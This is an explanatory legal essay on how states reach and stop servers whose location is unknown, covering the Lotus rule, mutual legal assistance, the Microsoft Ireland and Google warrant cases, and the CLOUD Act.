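# Reaching and stopping servers whose location is unknown: the law of remote access, from cloud evidence to distributed AI systems

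## Why a server's location matters in law, and how it becomes unknown

Remote access means reaching data or a computer over a network instead of going to where it is. Police use it to read email accounts, copy files from cloud storage and sometimes remove malicious software from other people's machines. The law on remote access grew out of the law on searching houses and offices, which depends on location. A court with authority over the place gives permission, and if the place is abroad, the state there has to agree. Cloud storage and anonymity tools make the location hard to determine. The same rules would bind a government that wanted to halt an AI system running on machines in several countries, or in countries it could not identify.

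Suppose a detective has arrested a suspected drug trafficker and lawfully obtained the password to his mail account. She can open the account from her desk, but on the traditional view, whether she may do so depends on where the messages are stored. They may be on a server nearby, in Ireland, or partly in Singapore, and she cannot tell which from her screen.

Detectives encounter this case in practice. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, sponsors the main treaty on the subject, the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. The organisation's *Transborder access and jurisdiction* (2012), written by a group of officials from the treaty's member states, lists access with a lawfully obtained password among the practices that governments had reported. It also found that police in many countries were already reading data on computers abroad, often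 going further than the treaty provides.

### Making law and carrying it out

International lawyers distinguish between prescriptive and enforcement jurisdiction. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to make its law apply to conduct, and it can reach beyond the state's borders. For example, a state may make it a crime for its citizens to bribe officials anywhere in the world. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to carry out the law through acts such as searches, seizures and shutdowns. It normally ends at the border, so the same state may not send officers to search the briber's office in another country.

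The usual authority for the split is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. The French steamer *Lotus* had collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers. When the *Lotus* reached Turkey, the authorities there prosecuted one of its officers, Lieutenant Demons, for manslaughter. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that permitted the prosecution. The Court held instead that international law leaves states wide discretion to apply their laws, in their own courts, to events elsewhere, so Turkey was in breach only if a rule forbade the prosecution. It found no such rule.

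But earlier in the judgment, the Court had said that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it. Turkey could try Demons because he had entered its territory. If Turkish police had gone to Marseille to arrest him, they would have broken this rule, however strong the case against him.

Most lawyers today think the Court gave states too much freedom to prescribe law for conduct abroad. They expect a state to show some recognised link with the conduct it regulates, such as the offender's nationality. The Court's limit on enforcement is much more widely accepted. The fact that gives a state the right to act is called a connecting factor, and for a search it has nearly always been the location of the thing searched.

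This does not immediately settle whether a detective acts abroad when she searches a foreign server from her desk. The argument that she does is based on the effects of her commands. The server carries them out where it is located, opening files and sending her copies, and she is using official power over somebody who has not agreed to it. If she travelled to the server and searched it in person, nobody would doubt that she was searching on foreign soil. On this view, a remote search is no different, because the machine being searched is still in the host state, the state where the server is located.

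The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the international law on cyber operations, treats police hacking into a suspect's computer abroad as enforcement abroad, according to *Data Extraterritoriality*, a 2017 essay by Kristen Eichensehr. The manual's Rule 11 generally confines enforcement to a state's own territory, unless the other state consents or international law specifically grants the power. Passwords were a harder case. Under the manual, police who trick someone into giving up the log-in for a closed online forum on a foreign server are acting within their own territory, provided that the forum is "meant to be accessible" from their country.

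Under that test, the detective with the mail password might be acting lawfully after all. Eichensehr objects that the *Manual* does not specify whose intention counts. The provider (the company that runs the mail service) may intend its accounts to be opened from anywhere, while the account holder does not. She also doubts that there was any settled law on this point to restate. The mailbox case therefore remains disputed. The case of a private machine that its owner never opened to outsiders is much clearer. The orthodox view is that entering it from another country requires the host state's agreement.

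### Asking the other state

States ordinarily get that agreement through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence or act for it. A prosecutor or police agency drafts the request. A central authority, usually in the justice ministry, checks it, translates it if necessary and sends it to its counterpart abroad. The counterpart checks that it complies with local law and passes it to a local prosecutor, who asks a court for an order. Police then collect the data, someone checks it against the request, and it goes back through the same chain. If the request fails a formal check along the way, part of the process has to be repeated.

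The Council of Europe's *T-CY assessment report* (2014), from the committee of states that oversees the Budapest Convention, concluded that response times of six to 24 months "appear to be the norm" for this procedure and that investigators give up on many requests. The figure is rough because it comes from questionnaires, not case files. Ten states complained of delays in that range, and most of the states that replied had no statistics on how often they used the procedure. Police behaviour also suggests that the procedure works poorly. Informal exchanges between police forces outnumbered formal requests by roughly ten to fifty to one, although courts often cannot accept as evidence what police learn informally.

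Armenia and Belgium also described a vicious circle in which the foreign state would not help without a formal request, but the request had to contain facts that only that state could supply. Six countries reported cases in which the data no longer existed.

A later working group of the same committee noted in the Council of Europe's *Criminal justice access to electronic evidence in the cloud* (2016) that mutual legal assistance assumes the location of the data is known, because otherwise nobody can tell which state to ask. The treaty's faster tools have the same weakness. One state can ask another to preserve data while it prepares the formal request, and each member keeps a contact point open day and night, but an officer still has to decide which country to contact.

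Even the suspect's consent does not solve this problem. Article 32b of the Budapest Convention lets police read data in another member state without asking that state, if a person with lawful authority over the data agrees. In the committee's example, which is close to the opening case, officers arrest a suspected drug trafficker while his mailbox is open on his tablet, and he consents to their looking. They may do so under the article if they are sure that the data is in another member state, but they cannot be sure if they do not know where it is.

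### Where the phrase comes from

Officials had discussed searches across borders since the 1980s. In 1995 the Council of Europe's ministers called an agreement on the matter urgent, but they were considering searches that extend from one computer to another in a foreign jurisdiction, and did not mention that the jurisdiction might be unknown. Cloud storage raised that possibility. In January 2010 Joseph Schwerha's paper for the Council of Europe's cybercrime project included a section on the law that applies "when you do not know where data was stored". That August, Jan Spoenle (2010) called the problem "the loss of location" in *Cloud Computing and cybercrime investigations*, a discussion paper for the same project, and the name stuck.

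Spoenle used Gmail and Dropbox as examples. A user can open a message or file at any time, while the provider's software keeps moving the data between servers in several countries to save money and keep the service running. The software also keeps mirrored and cached copies. Spoenle wrote that even the provider may not know exactly where a given item is, and that location had therefore "ceased to function" as the constant that lawyers took it to be.

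He was careful to separate this from mere delay. If the cloud only made it slower to work out which state to ask, police could grumble and obey the territorial rule anyway. His complaint was that when nobody can determine the place now or predict it for next week, the choice of law comes down to coincidence. Getting the provider to locate the data first would not cure that, in his view, since it could lead to forum shopping, which means picking the legal system that suits one best. (His own remedy was to tie the right of access to whoever has the power of disposal over the data.)

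"Loss of location" has come to mean that authorities cannot tell which state the data or server they need is in, or that its location keeps changing. This differs from the problem of an unfriendly host state, where there is at least a government to negotiate with. The law professor Jennifer Daskal asks separately what police should do about a device whose location is unknown and about a device in a country that is unwilling or unable to help.

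Storing data abroad does not by itself cause loss of location either. When Microsoft fought a US warrant for a mailbox in Ireland, it chose each user's regional data centre by the country the user had entered at sign-up. It moved the mailbox there and deleted most of what it had held in the United States. The user might have lied about the country, but Microsoft knew that the mail was in Dublin, and the mail would still be there when a request reached the Irish authorities.

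The problem Spoenle named has three technical causes: providers copy or split data across countries, their networks move it automatically, and some people hide the machine. These causes often occur together, but it helps to consider them separately because the person who could identify the location, if anyone can, is different in each case.

### Copies and fragments

Copying is the lesser problem. If a provider mirrors a mailbox in three countries, each of those states could in principle seize a complete copy. An investigator who knew all three locations could choose one and proceed with the case.

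Splitting a file is worse, because afterwards no single country holds the whole file. The clearest account of splitting comes from litigation in 2016 and 2017, when Google resisted search warrants in federal courts in Pennsylvania and California. In each case, Google and the government agreed on a statement of how Google's network worked. These statements deserve more trust than either side's arguments, since both sides signed them. According to the facts Magistrate Judge Thomas Rueter set out in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google* (2017), Google may break a user's file into parts and store them in different countries at the same time. These parts are called "shards". A later opinion in the same litigation, *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google* (2017), gives the example of a Word document attached to an email.

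A shard is useless on its own, because the text appears only when Google's network collects the shards and joins them. The government's lawyers called a shard a piece of "coded gibberish", and although they were arguing a case, Google's design supports their description. Even if a cooperative foreign judge ordered the seizure of every disk in a data centre that held one shard, the police would get only a fragment that nobody could read.

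The host state's authorities would also struggle to discover that the data is on their territory. The Council of Europe's 2016 working group pointed out that even a state with a server farm on its territory would lack sufficient grounds to believe that particular data was on those servers, and so could not get a search warrant. Even if it got one, encryption might defeat the search, and the keys might be held by a person or company in yet another jurisdiction. The account holder normally does not know where the copies or pieces of the data are.

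The only remaining party that might know where the pieces are is the provider. Its system must be able to find every piece to open the document for the user, so the company has the information in some form. But its employees may not be able to use that information to identify the country each piece is in. In Google's case, whether they could depended on the date.

### Data that moves by itself

Both sides agreed that Google's network automatically moved some types of data, including some that the warrants covered, from one location to another as often as needed for performance, reliability and "other efficiencies". They also agreed that the country where the data was stored could therefore change between the time an officer applies for a warrant and the time Google receives it.

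Data may move to another country within days, but a request for mutual legal assistance takes at least six months, if the 2014 assessment is right. A location that was correct when the request was drafted may therefore be useless by the time a foreign court acts. The government emphasized this problem in the Pennsylvania case. Its brief gave a hypothetical example of data that is in Finland or Singapore one day and Chile or Belgium the next, and concluded that "no one knows which country to ask". That conclusion follows from the agreed facts if the data moves that often, but the agreed facts don't include how often it moved.

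A warrant in the California case shows what the design did to actual mailboxes. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler (2017), in *In the Matter of the Search of Content Stored at Premises Controlled*, recorded that Google was handing over only what it had confirmed to be in the United States. For most of the accounts it produced the emails and left out the attachments, because it could not confirm where those were. For two accounts it produced no mail at all, since everything lay exclusively outside the country. Nobody at Google had decided any of this. As Beeler remarked, an algorithm distributed the information, whereas Microsoft had tied storage to the user's reported location. (Both judges ordered Google to produce the rest.)

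In January 2017 Google's lawyers told the Pennsylvania court that the company could not then, for all its services, determine where data was at a particular moment and produce it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulation and Joint Request to Close Matter Administratively; Order* (2022), which Google's lawyers also signed and which closed the California case, gives a fuller history. In mid-2016 Google could not always determine which country data was in. The tool it used to answer warrants gathered data from all its servers regardless of location and saved the result in the United States, which had been adequate as long as the data's origin was not an issue.

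Then a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft, which made location matter, and Google began building what the parties call location-aware tools. The work ran from autumn 2016 to spring 2017. By November 2016, the tools let Google identify more of the data as stored in the United States and produce it. But they were far from complete. Google had no tool for preserving photographs without bringing them into the country, and the user deleted six photographs covered by the warrant before anyone noticed the gap.

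This evidence suggests that the provider can locate moving data if it builds tools for each service, at some expense. Google's tools, however, only had to determine whether an item was in the United States, because that was all Google needed to know to comply with its reading of the appeals court's ruling. A prosecutor drafting a treaty request needs to know which foreign country holds the item, and the item must stay there until someone in that country acts on the request.

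### Hidden machines

The third cause is the use of intermediaries that hide a machine's address, which can conceal the location of even a single ordinary computer that never moves, with no cloud involved. A machine on the internet has a numerical address, which usually leads to a company that can say where the machine is or who rents it. A proxy is an intermediate computer that relays traffic, so the recipient sees the proxy's address instead of the sender's. A virtual private network does much the same through an encrypted tunnel.

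Tor, a free anonymity network, sends traffic through a chain of relays, normally three, that volunteers run in many countries. It encrypts the traffic in layers, so each relay has the addresses of only the machines directly before and after it. Tor can conceal a server's address as well as a visitor's. The server and the visitor each build a chain of relays to a meeting point inside the network, through which they exchange data without either receiving the other's address.

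The Council of Europe's working group warned in 2016 that when attackers conceal where an attack comes from, tracing it can lead police to routers and servers in unknown jurisdictions. At each step back, police may then have to ask whose permission they need, which is the question the tracing was supposed to answer.

Who can find a hidden server depends on how its owner hid it. The operator of a single commercial proxy can see both ends of the connection, so if police can identify the operator and it keeps logs, an order to that company may be enough. With Tor, no single company sees both ends. The relay next to the hidden server sees the server's address but cannot tell what the visitor is looking at, and the relays nearer the visitor never see the server's address. The company that rents out the hardware knows which rack the server occupies but may not know that it is the machine police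 in another country are looking for. The information needed to locate the server is therefore scattered among people who do not know they hold it, and nobody can put it together on request.

Police can also get into the machine and make it reveal its own address. But entering the machine is the act that requires the host state's agreement, and police would have to do it to learn which state that is. They don't have this problem with sharded mail, because they can at least go to Google.

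### Place, or knowledge of place?

An obvious objection to the phrase "loss of location" is that data always has a location, since every byte is on a disk or chip in a building in some country. On this view, investigators lose only their knowledge of where the data is. The working group of 2016 granted that in theory data "may always have a location", and Eichensehr argues that the problem is that data may be anywhere. The Council of Europe has partly adopted the correction. It now tends to write "loss of (knowledge of) location", and its December 2024 assessment of search powers still has a section under that heading.

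The wording affects the legal argument. If the data had no location, a remote search would not touch any state's territory and the *Lotus* limit would not apply. If the location exists but is unknown, the detective is entering a server in some state's territory, and her inability to name that state does not weaken its claim to be asked. It is then also fair to ask how hard anyone tried to find the location. In half a year, Google's engineers made much more progress on this than the company's legal position in mid-2016 had suggested they would.

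The objection seems right for a server behind Tor, because the machine is in one country and learning which one would restore the old rules. It works less well for split data. Even with a complete and current map of the shards, a detective would have only a list of countries, none of which could hand her a readable document, and the list might be out of date by the evening. The appeals court in the Microsoft case had assumed that messages in the cloud have a discernible physical location. Rueter declined to make that assumption about Google, whose technology he called "changeable and divisible". A treaty request requires a single state able to deliver the file, and in a case like that, more knowledge would not reveal one.

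Someone may also benefit when the location of data is unknown. The 2016 working group thought it conceivable that a provider would systematically move data around to keep it from police. The agreed facts show no such motive at Google, whose network moved data for speed and reliability. But while Google treated location as decisive, it withheld any data it could not locate. That included data stored abroad, and it must also have included any data that was in the United States without Google knowing it, where an ordinary warrant could have reached it.

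## Ordering the provider to hand over data: the Microsoft Ireland and Google warrants

Investigators who cannot tell which state to ask for help can turn to the provider. A court issues a production order requiring the company to hand over the data, and its staff retrieve it remotely. Nobody needs to know where the server is, as long as the company is within the court's jurisdiction. Microsoft and the US government litigated for more than four years over whether an American court could make such an order for email stored abroad, without getting a final answer.

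### The warrant and the mailbox in Dublin

The law in dispute was the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It forbids email and storage companies to disclose their customers' messages, with some exceptions. Section 2703 sets out when the government can compel disclosure. The government can get a customer's name and similar details with a subpoena, which orders the company to hand over documents and requires no prior finding by a judge. It generally needs a warrant to get the messages themselves, so a judge must first find probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime.

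Officers serve this warrant on the provider, and the provider's employees, not the officers, find the messages and send them in. Congress had called the document a warrant, but it worked like a subpoena, and most of the later argument was about whether its name or its function mattered.

On 4 December 2013 Magistrate Judge James Francis, in New York, issued a warrant for an MSN email account after finding probable cause that someone was using it for drug trafficking. Agents served the warrant on Microsoft at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. The company handed over the account records it kept in the United States. It then found that the emails were in its Dublin data centre, and asked the court to quash the part of the warrant that covered them.

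According to the Second Circuit's later appeal ruling, *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), both sides agreed that the emails were in Ireland. Microsoft also acknowledged that staff in the United States could collect them with a database program, without going to Dublin. The court had no evidence of who the customer was or where they lived.

Francis ruled for the government in 2014. He described the warrant as a hybrid that required a judge's approval like a search warrant but operated like a subpoena. American courts had long held that someone who receives a subpoena must produce whatever he controls, wherever he keeps it. In *Marc Rich* (1983), the Second Circuit made a Swiss commodities trader produce records from abroad for a tax investigation. Francis also thought it unworkable to rely on treaty requests instead, because they were slow, many countries had no treaty with the United States,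 and a criminal could put his mail out of reach by giving Microsoft a false address. Chief Judge Loretta Preska upheld his decision that July.

The court then held Microsoft in contempt, a finding that Microsoft and the government had agreed to so that the appeal could go ahead. A party usually cannot appeal against a refusal to quash until a court has held it in contempt for disobeying.

### How the appeals court placed the search in Ireland

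The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reversed the ruling on 14 July 2016. Judge Susan Carney wrote for the majority. Judge Gerard Lynch (2016) agreed with the result but gave his own reasons.

Carney treated the case as a question of what Congress had authorised in 1986. American courts presume that an act of Congress applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. This presumption against extraterritoriality exists partly to prevent accidental clashes with foreign law.

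The Supreme Court had set out a two-step test in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). A judge first looks for a clear sign that Congress meant the law to apply abroad. There was none here, as the government conceded. A second step is then needed because almost every dispute of this kind has some connection with the United States. The judge identifies the "focus" of the law, meaning what it mainly regulates or protects, and asks where the conduct relevant to that focus took place. The law applies if that conduct took place in the United States, but not if it took place abroad, regardless of where other conduct occurred.

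The outcome therefore depended on two choices. The first was the Act's focus, which Carney decided was privacy. Congress had passed the Act as part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. Its main sections forbid outsiders to break into stored messages and forbid providers to reveal them, with an exception for disclosure to the government. She also gave weight to the word "warrant", because American warrants have traditionally authorised searches of particular places inside the country.

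She then held that the invasion of privacy happens where someone gains access to the protected messages. That was Dublin, where Microsoft would seize them as the government's agent. On this view, neither the customer's nationality nor the fact that Microsoft is an American company mattered.

Carney also rejected the comparison with subpoenas. The company in *Marc Rich* had to produce its own business records, whereas Microsoft was storing a customer's emails. Her court had never upheld a subpoena that required a mere caretaker to bring someone else's material from abroad.

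The weakest part of this reasoning is the step from protecting privacy to placing the invasion of privacy in Dublin. The invasion could equally be said to happen where the customer lives, where the Microsoft employee types the command, or where the agent reads the mail. A writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy was not sure that the majority had explained its choice at all. Carney returned to the point in January 2017, in the opinions that accompanied the Second Circuit's refusal to rehear the case (*Microsoft Corp. v. United States*, 2017). She admitted that looking for privacy's physical location was "an elusive inquiry, at best". But she argued that the Act ties its protection to the storage of messages and punishes intrusion into the "facility" that holds them, which suggests that the facility's location is the one that counts.

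The way providers retrieve data gives her some support. According to *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google*, for example, Google's staff send queries from California that direct servers in its data centres to identify, isolate and retrieve the material, so part of the work is done where the servers are.

### The government's answer

The government replied that a section 2703 warrant compels disclosure, and that Microsoft would make the disclosure in the United States. When it asked the full Second Circuit to rehear the case, four judges agreed with it and four voted against rehearing. The tie, on 24 January 2017, left Carney's ruling in force. It is weak evidence of what the court as a whole thought, because three active judges had stood aside and Carney was the only member of the original panel eligible to vote.

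The four dissenters each wrote an opinion, and José Cabranes made the most careful argument from the text. The section of the Act that forbids unauthorised access exempts whatever the provider itself authorises. Microsoft could therefore open the mailbox, copy it or move it to Redmond without a warrant, but it could not give the contents to an outsider. Cabranes concluded that even if the Act was about privacy, the conduct it regulated was disclosure. This reading fits the statute better than Carney's because it explains why Microsoft needed a warrant to disclose the contents but not to retrieve them.

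Reena Raggi distinguished between warrants directed at places and warrants directed at people. She wrote that search warrants stop at the border out of respect for foreign sovereignty, not to protect privacy. A section 2703 warrant is an order to a person, so only the person has to be in the United States. She also pointed out that if the Act did not apply to messages in Dublin, as the majority held, its ban on disclosing them might not apply either, and Microsoft's foreign-stored mail would lose the protection the majority wanted to secure.

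Carney answered that the dissenters' test would make every warrant domestic, since the American government always receives the data in the United States. She imagined an Irish provider with a US branch office, and an Irish citizen who opens an account with it in Ireland. The mail stays in Ireland, and handing it over would break Irish law. The dissenters would apparently still call the order domestic if the US branch could open the mailbox.

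They disagreed on how to respond. Cabranes accepted the result, as long as a judge had found probable cause and the provider made the disclosure inside the United States. Raggi preferred to wait until such a case arose. Christopher Droney thought the situation would be "quite different" if the provider were based abroad. Because all four had joined one another's opinions, it is hard to say how far their theory reached beyond American companies.

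Microsoft's lawyer warned at the appeal hearing that other governments would use the same power to demand Americans' mail from companies with offices on their soil. According to The Hill's *Judge goads Congress in Microsoft warrant case*, the Justice Department admitted to "some concern" about this, but said that international law normally lets a country compel the companies within its jurisdiction. Dennis Jacobs, another of the dissenters, thought Congress should look into the issue. Carney argued that the worry showed people still care where data is, because otherwise Americans would have no reason to mind a foreign court reaching data on a server in their country.

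### Judge Lynch and the Irish government

Lynch thought the case very close. He denied that it was about privacy, because the government had shown a judge probable cause, which would have been enough to let agents force their way into Microsoft's headquarters and take a server. Under the majority's rule, no warrant could reach mail stored abroad, even mail describing a terrorist plot, unless Microsoft chose to move it to the United States, which its contract with the customer allowed.

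Lynch would have preferred to consider the customer's nationality and residence. Ireland would have a serious grievance if the United States took an Irish citizen's email from a server in Ireland, through a company that had sold him the service there. But if an American living in the United States had lied about his address so that Microsoft would store his email abroad, Lynch thought it "remarkably formalistic" to treat a demand for that email as an application of American law in Ireland.

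Nobody had told the court which kind of customer this was. Lynch relied on the presumption, since Congress could hardly have thought about worldwide cloud storage in 1986, and he asked Congress to write a better law. He suggested that the law could make access depend on the customer's nationality, the seriousness of the crime, or whether other methods had failed.

The Irish government took part in the case but did not ask for the emails to be withheld from US authorities. The US government had implied that any conflict with Irish law was speculative unless Ireland came to court and asserted it. Ireland (2014) replied in a brief to the Second Circuit that a state never gives up its sovereignty by staying out of foreign proceedings. The brief, which Courthouse News quoted, also offered to consider a request under the two countries' 2001 treaty "as expeditiously as possible".

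When the case reached the Supreme Court, Ireland still regarded the treaty as the proper route, which the US government considered slow and often futile. Ireland (2017) formally supported neither party, but Ropes & Gray's *Global Perspectives on High Court Microsoft Warrant Case* (2018), a law firm's summary, noted that Ireland urged the justices to uphold the Second Circuit's ruling unless that court had made an obvious error.

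The treaty route looked fairly promising here. The whole mailbox was in a single known state, which had a treaty with the United States and had promised a quick answer. The Microsoft case raised the question of whether a state may bypass the host state when it knows which state that is. The Google warrants showed what happened to Carney's rule when nobody knew which state held the data.

### The Google warrants

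Carney's ruling bound only the federal courts in her circuit, but the large providers changed their practice nationwide. Google, which had routinely produced foreign-stored data in response to warrants, stopped doing so. Yahoo told investigators that it would not even preserve data held abroad, so a user might delete it before a treaty request arrived. These decisions affected many investigations. In the second half of 2015, Google alone had received 3,716 warrants covering 9,412 accounts, according to figures the government gave the Second Circuit.

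The government asked courts elsewhere to reject the ruling, and the Pennsylvania case suited its purpose well because the account holders lived in the United States and the suspected crimes had taken place there. The only foreign element was where Google's network had stored the data.

Magistrate Judge Rueter ruled for the government in February 2017. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that Carney was right that the Act's focus is privacy. To decide where the invasion of privacy happened, he considered the seizure and the search separately, using case law on the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and seizures.

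Under that case law, a seizure is a meaningful interference with someone's possession of a thing, and copying usually does not qualify. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), a policeman wrote down the serial numbers of a stereo he suspected was stolen, and the Supreme Court held that he had not seized anything. Rueter reasoned that Google likewise seizes nothing when it transfers a user's files to California, because it regularly moves files between data centres without telling the user, who can still open them.

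A search happens when someone infringes a reasonable expectation of privacy. Rueter held that collecting the files from foreign data centres created only the potential for an infringement, and that the search would happen when FBI agents read the files in Pennsylvania.

Other courts reached the same result with a shorter argument. In California, Beeler followed the Second Circuit's dissenters. She held that the Act regulates disclosure, and that Google would disclose the data from its headquarters, the only place where it could retrieve and deliver it. Judge Juan Sánchez affirmed Rueter's order later in 2017, holding in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google* that the relevant places are where the provider is and where it discloses the data. By his count, every magistrate judge and district court to consider the question since the Microsoft ruling, all of them trial-level courts,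 had rejected Carney's analysis.

Rueter's reasoning would also treat some police work abroad as domestic. If FBI agents had walked into a Dublin data centre, copied a disk without looking at its contents, and read the copy at home, then by his definitions they would have seized and searched nothing in Ireland. The Irish government would still have had an excellent case that foreign police had worked on its territory without permission. Under the Google warrants, Google, which already held the data lawfully, did the retrieving on an order it received at home. Beeler and Sánchez relied on that difference, and their reasoning does not depend on whether copying is a seizure.

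### Data that no order could reach

The government's most effective argument in Pennsylvania was that, if Google won, a warrant would reach only the data that happened to be in the United States when Google collected it. Investigators would have to rely on treaty requests for the rest, but would have no country to send them to.

Even if the government had guessed the right country, a request to that country might not have helped. Google allowed only its legal team to open users' content in response to official demands, and the whole team worked in the United States. A foreign court willing to assist would have had no Google employee on its territory who could carry out its order. The government concluded that some data was "never" accessible through compulsory process, even though it knew the data existed and could describe it in a warrant application. When Google's lawyer had to say at the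 hearing how else the government might get the data, he suggested that it could work to reform the Act.

The claim seems close to the truth as a description of Google's network in January 2017, and Google's lawyer identified no existing procedure that would have disproved it. But "never" was too strong as a prediction, because Google could have authorised staff in other countries and was already building its location-aware tools. The Act also let providers hand over messages voluntarily in an emergency that threatened someone's life.

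When the dissenters raised the same problem, Carney replied that split files had not been part of the case before her panel and were one more reason for a new statute. That was a fair answer for a judge, but it left other courts with a rule that depended on the place of access and no way to apply it to a document whose pieces lay in several unidentified countries.

Lynch's approach would have coped much better. The Pennsylvania account holders were Americans living in the United States, so a court following him could have enforced the warrants without finding a single server. In his scheme the connecting factor is largely the person whose mail it is. (The difficulty comes back when investigators don't know who the account holder is, a possibility Carney had raised against him.)

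### Did the courts answer the sovereignty objection?

The sovereignty objection is that an American court overrides another state's authority when it orders a company to fetch data stored in that state. Rueter's main reply was that Google could not say with any certainty "which foreign country's sovereignty would be implicated". He added that courts should be guided by realities, not by possibilities and legal abstractions.

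This shows only that nobody could name the states concerned, which does not weaken their claim to be asked. Rueter also held that the warrants would not interfere with any foreign nation's sovereignty "in any ascertainable way", because the FBI would read the data in Pennsylvania. But the objection is to what happens on the foreign servers before that.

A better reply appears in one of Lynch's footnotes, where he cites the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law*, an influential American summary of the subject. According to the *Restatement*, a US court may order a person under its jurisdiction to produce information held abroad, but US officers may carry out their functions in another state only with that state's consent. On this view, a production order is enforcement within the United States against a company present there, and it respects the *Lotus* limit because no American official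 acts abroad.

That reply is strong, but Lynch himself observed that some foreign governments might disagree, and an American restatement cannot bind them. Carney found it hard to believe that Ireland's interests were unaffected when an American judge told a company to "collect" data there and "import" it.

Daskal had proposed a test that would have addressed the objection directly. Under it, a court would ask whether the order interferes with a foreign state's power to set its own privacy rules for data on its servers. Rueter mentioned the test but did not apply it, citing Cabranes's view that a judge may not treat a warrant as extraterritorial merely because it might offend another country. Cabranes was right about the *Morrison* test, because it concerns what Congress intended. But a ruling on what Congress intended cannot settle whether the host state has a legitimate complaint.

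The judges who ruled against Google decided that Congress had authorised these orders, and mostly did not address other states' claims. This probably did little harm in the Google cases, because a country loses little when Google collects an unreadable fragment of an American's email that the country had no means of knowing it held. Ireland had a much stronger claim to be asked about a complete mailbox in Dublin.

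### The Supreme Court and the end of the case

The government took the Microsoft case to the Supreme Court, which agreed in October 2017 to hear it. The justices were to decide whether an American email provider must disclose messages it controls even if it stores them abroad. Michael Dreeben argued for the government and Joshua Rosenkranz for Microsoft on 27 February 2018.

Before the justices ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which became law on 23 March and required providers to produce data in their possession, custody or control wherever it is. The government then obtained a new warrant for the same emails, and both sides agreed that it replaced the one from 2013. In *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), an unsigned opinion dated 17 April, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the case was moot because the parties had nothing left to dispute. It vacated the Second Circuit's judgment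 and told the lower courts to cancel the contempt finding and the 2014 refusal to quash the 2013 warrant. The Court never decided how far the 1986 Act had reached.

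## The CLOUD Act and other laws that disregard where data is stored

Congress settled the question in the Microsoft case in March 2018, when the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, added a one-sentence section, 2713, to the Stored Communications Act. The text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the US government's edition of its criminal code, requires a provider to "preserve, backup, or disclose" customer data in its possession, custody or control, whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

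Under the section, providers can no longer refuse to hand over data because a mailbox is in Dublin, or because they cannot tell which countries hold the pieces of a file. The section creates no new kind of order. Investigators still need a warrant for messages, only a subpoena for basic customer details, and a court order based on specific facts for most other records, such as whom the customer wrote to and when.

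The U.S. Department of Justice's white paper *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) called this a clarification that gave investigators no new authority. That is fair for most of the country, where trial courts had been rejecting the Second Circuit's reading since February 2017, but less so for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where that reading had been binding.

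### Possession, custody or control

The test comes from civil litigation, in which each side must hand over the relevant documents it controls. A company controls data that it has a legal right to obtain, and some courts also include data that it has the practical ability to obtain. Microsoft controlled the Dublin emails under either version of the test.

Control is harder to judge in corporate groups. Suppose an American company owns a German subsidiary that runs its own data centre with its own staff. The white paper says only that control over a subsidiary's data depends on the facts. A prosecutor would probably have a good case if the parent's engineers could log in to the German machines, and a much weaker one if only the subsidiary's employees could.

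A provider may also control a file without being able to read it. If the customer alone has the key, the provider can hand over only encrypted data. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to decrypt data, though it leaves governments free to require decryption under other laws.

The court also needs jurisdiction over the company, which is easy to show if the company is located in the United States. For a foreign company that serves American customers, the Justice Department expects courts to consider how much the company sought their business, for example through advertising, and how much they used the service. A foreign hosting firm that never sought American customers is probably outside the court's jurisdiction.

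### When a provider can object

The Act gives providers one new way to resist an order for the contents of messages. Under section 2703(h), in govinfo's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a "US person" (mainly citizens, permanent residents and American companies) and does not live in the United States. It must also reasonably believe that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". While the court considers the motion, the provider must preserve the data but usually does not have to produce it.

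The judge can grant the motion only after finding that disclosure would break the foreign law, that the customer is a foreigner living abroad, and that the interests of justice favour it. The listed factors for judging the interests of justice include the needs of the investigation, the foreign government's interests, the penalties the provider might face, and the customer's nationality and ties to the United States, but not the location of the data. Congress seems to have accepted part of Judge Lynch's suggestion that the customer should matter more than the server, but only for this exception.

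The motion is narrow because of how the Act defines a qualifying foreign government. Such a government must have an executive agreement with the United States in force under the Act, and its own law must give providers similar chances to object. Only Britain and Australia have agreements. A provider that faces a fine in Germany therefore cannot use the motion, even if the conflict with German law is clear.

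Where an agreement exists, a conflict is less likely because the partner government has lifted its restrictions for the orders the agreement covers. The motion is therefore useful mainly against orders outside the agreement, such as an ordinary US warrant for the mailbox of somebody living in London.

In other conflicts, providers have to rely on comity, the respect that courts show to foreign law. Congress expressly left the older case law on comity in place, but that case law gives judges wide discretion. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not take away an American court's power to order it.

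### Executive agreements

The other half of the Act deals with the opposite problem, which is that US law generally forbids American providers to give the contents of messages to foreign police. A British detective investigating a British suspect might therefore need American help just because the suspect used Gmail. Canadian requests for such help take roughly three to six months, according to Salgado (2026), in *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs*.

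An executive agreement removes the prohibition for certain orders. In the Justice Department's example, two British residents discuss a crime through an American provider. British authorities can send a British order directly to the company, and they do not have to show probable cause, because British law sets the standard. American law permits the company to comply but does not require it to. If the company refuses, Britain has to enforce the order under its own law.

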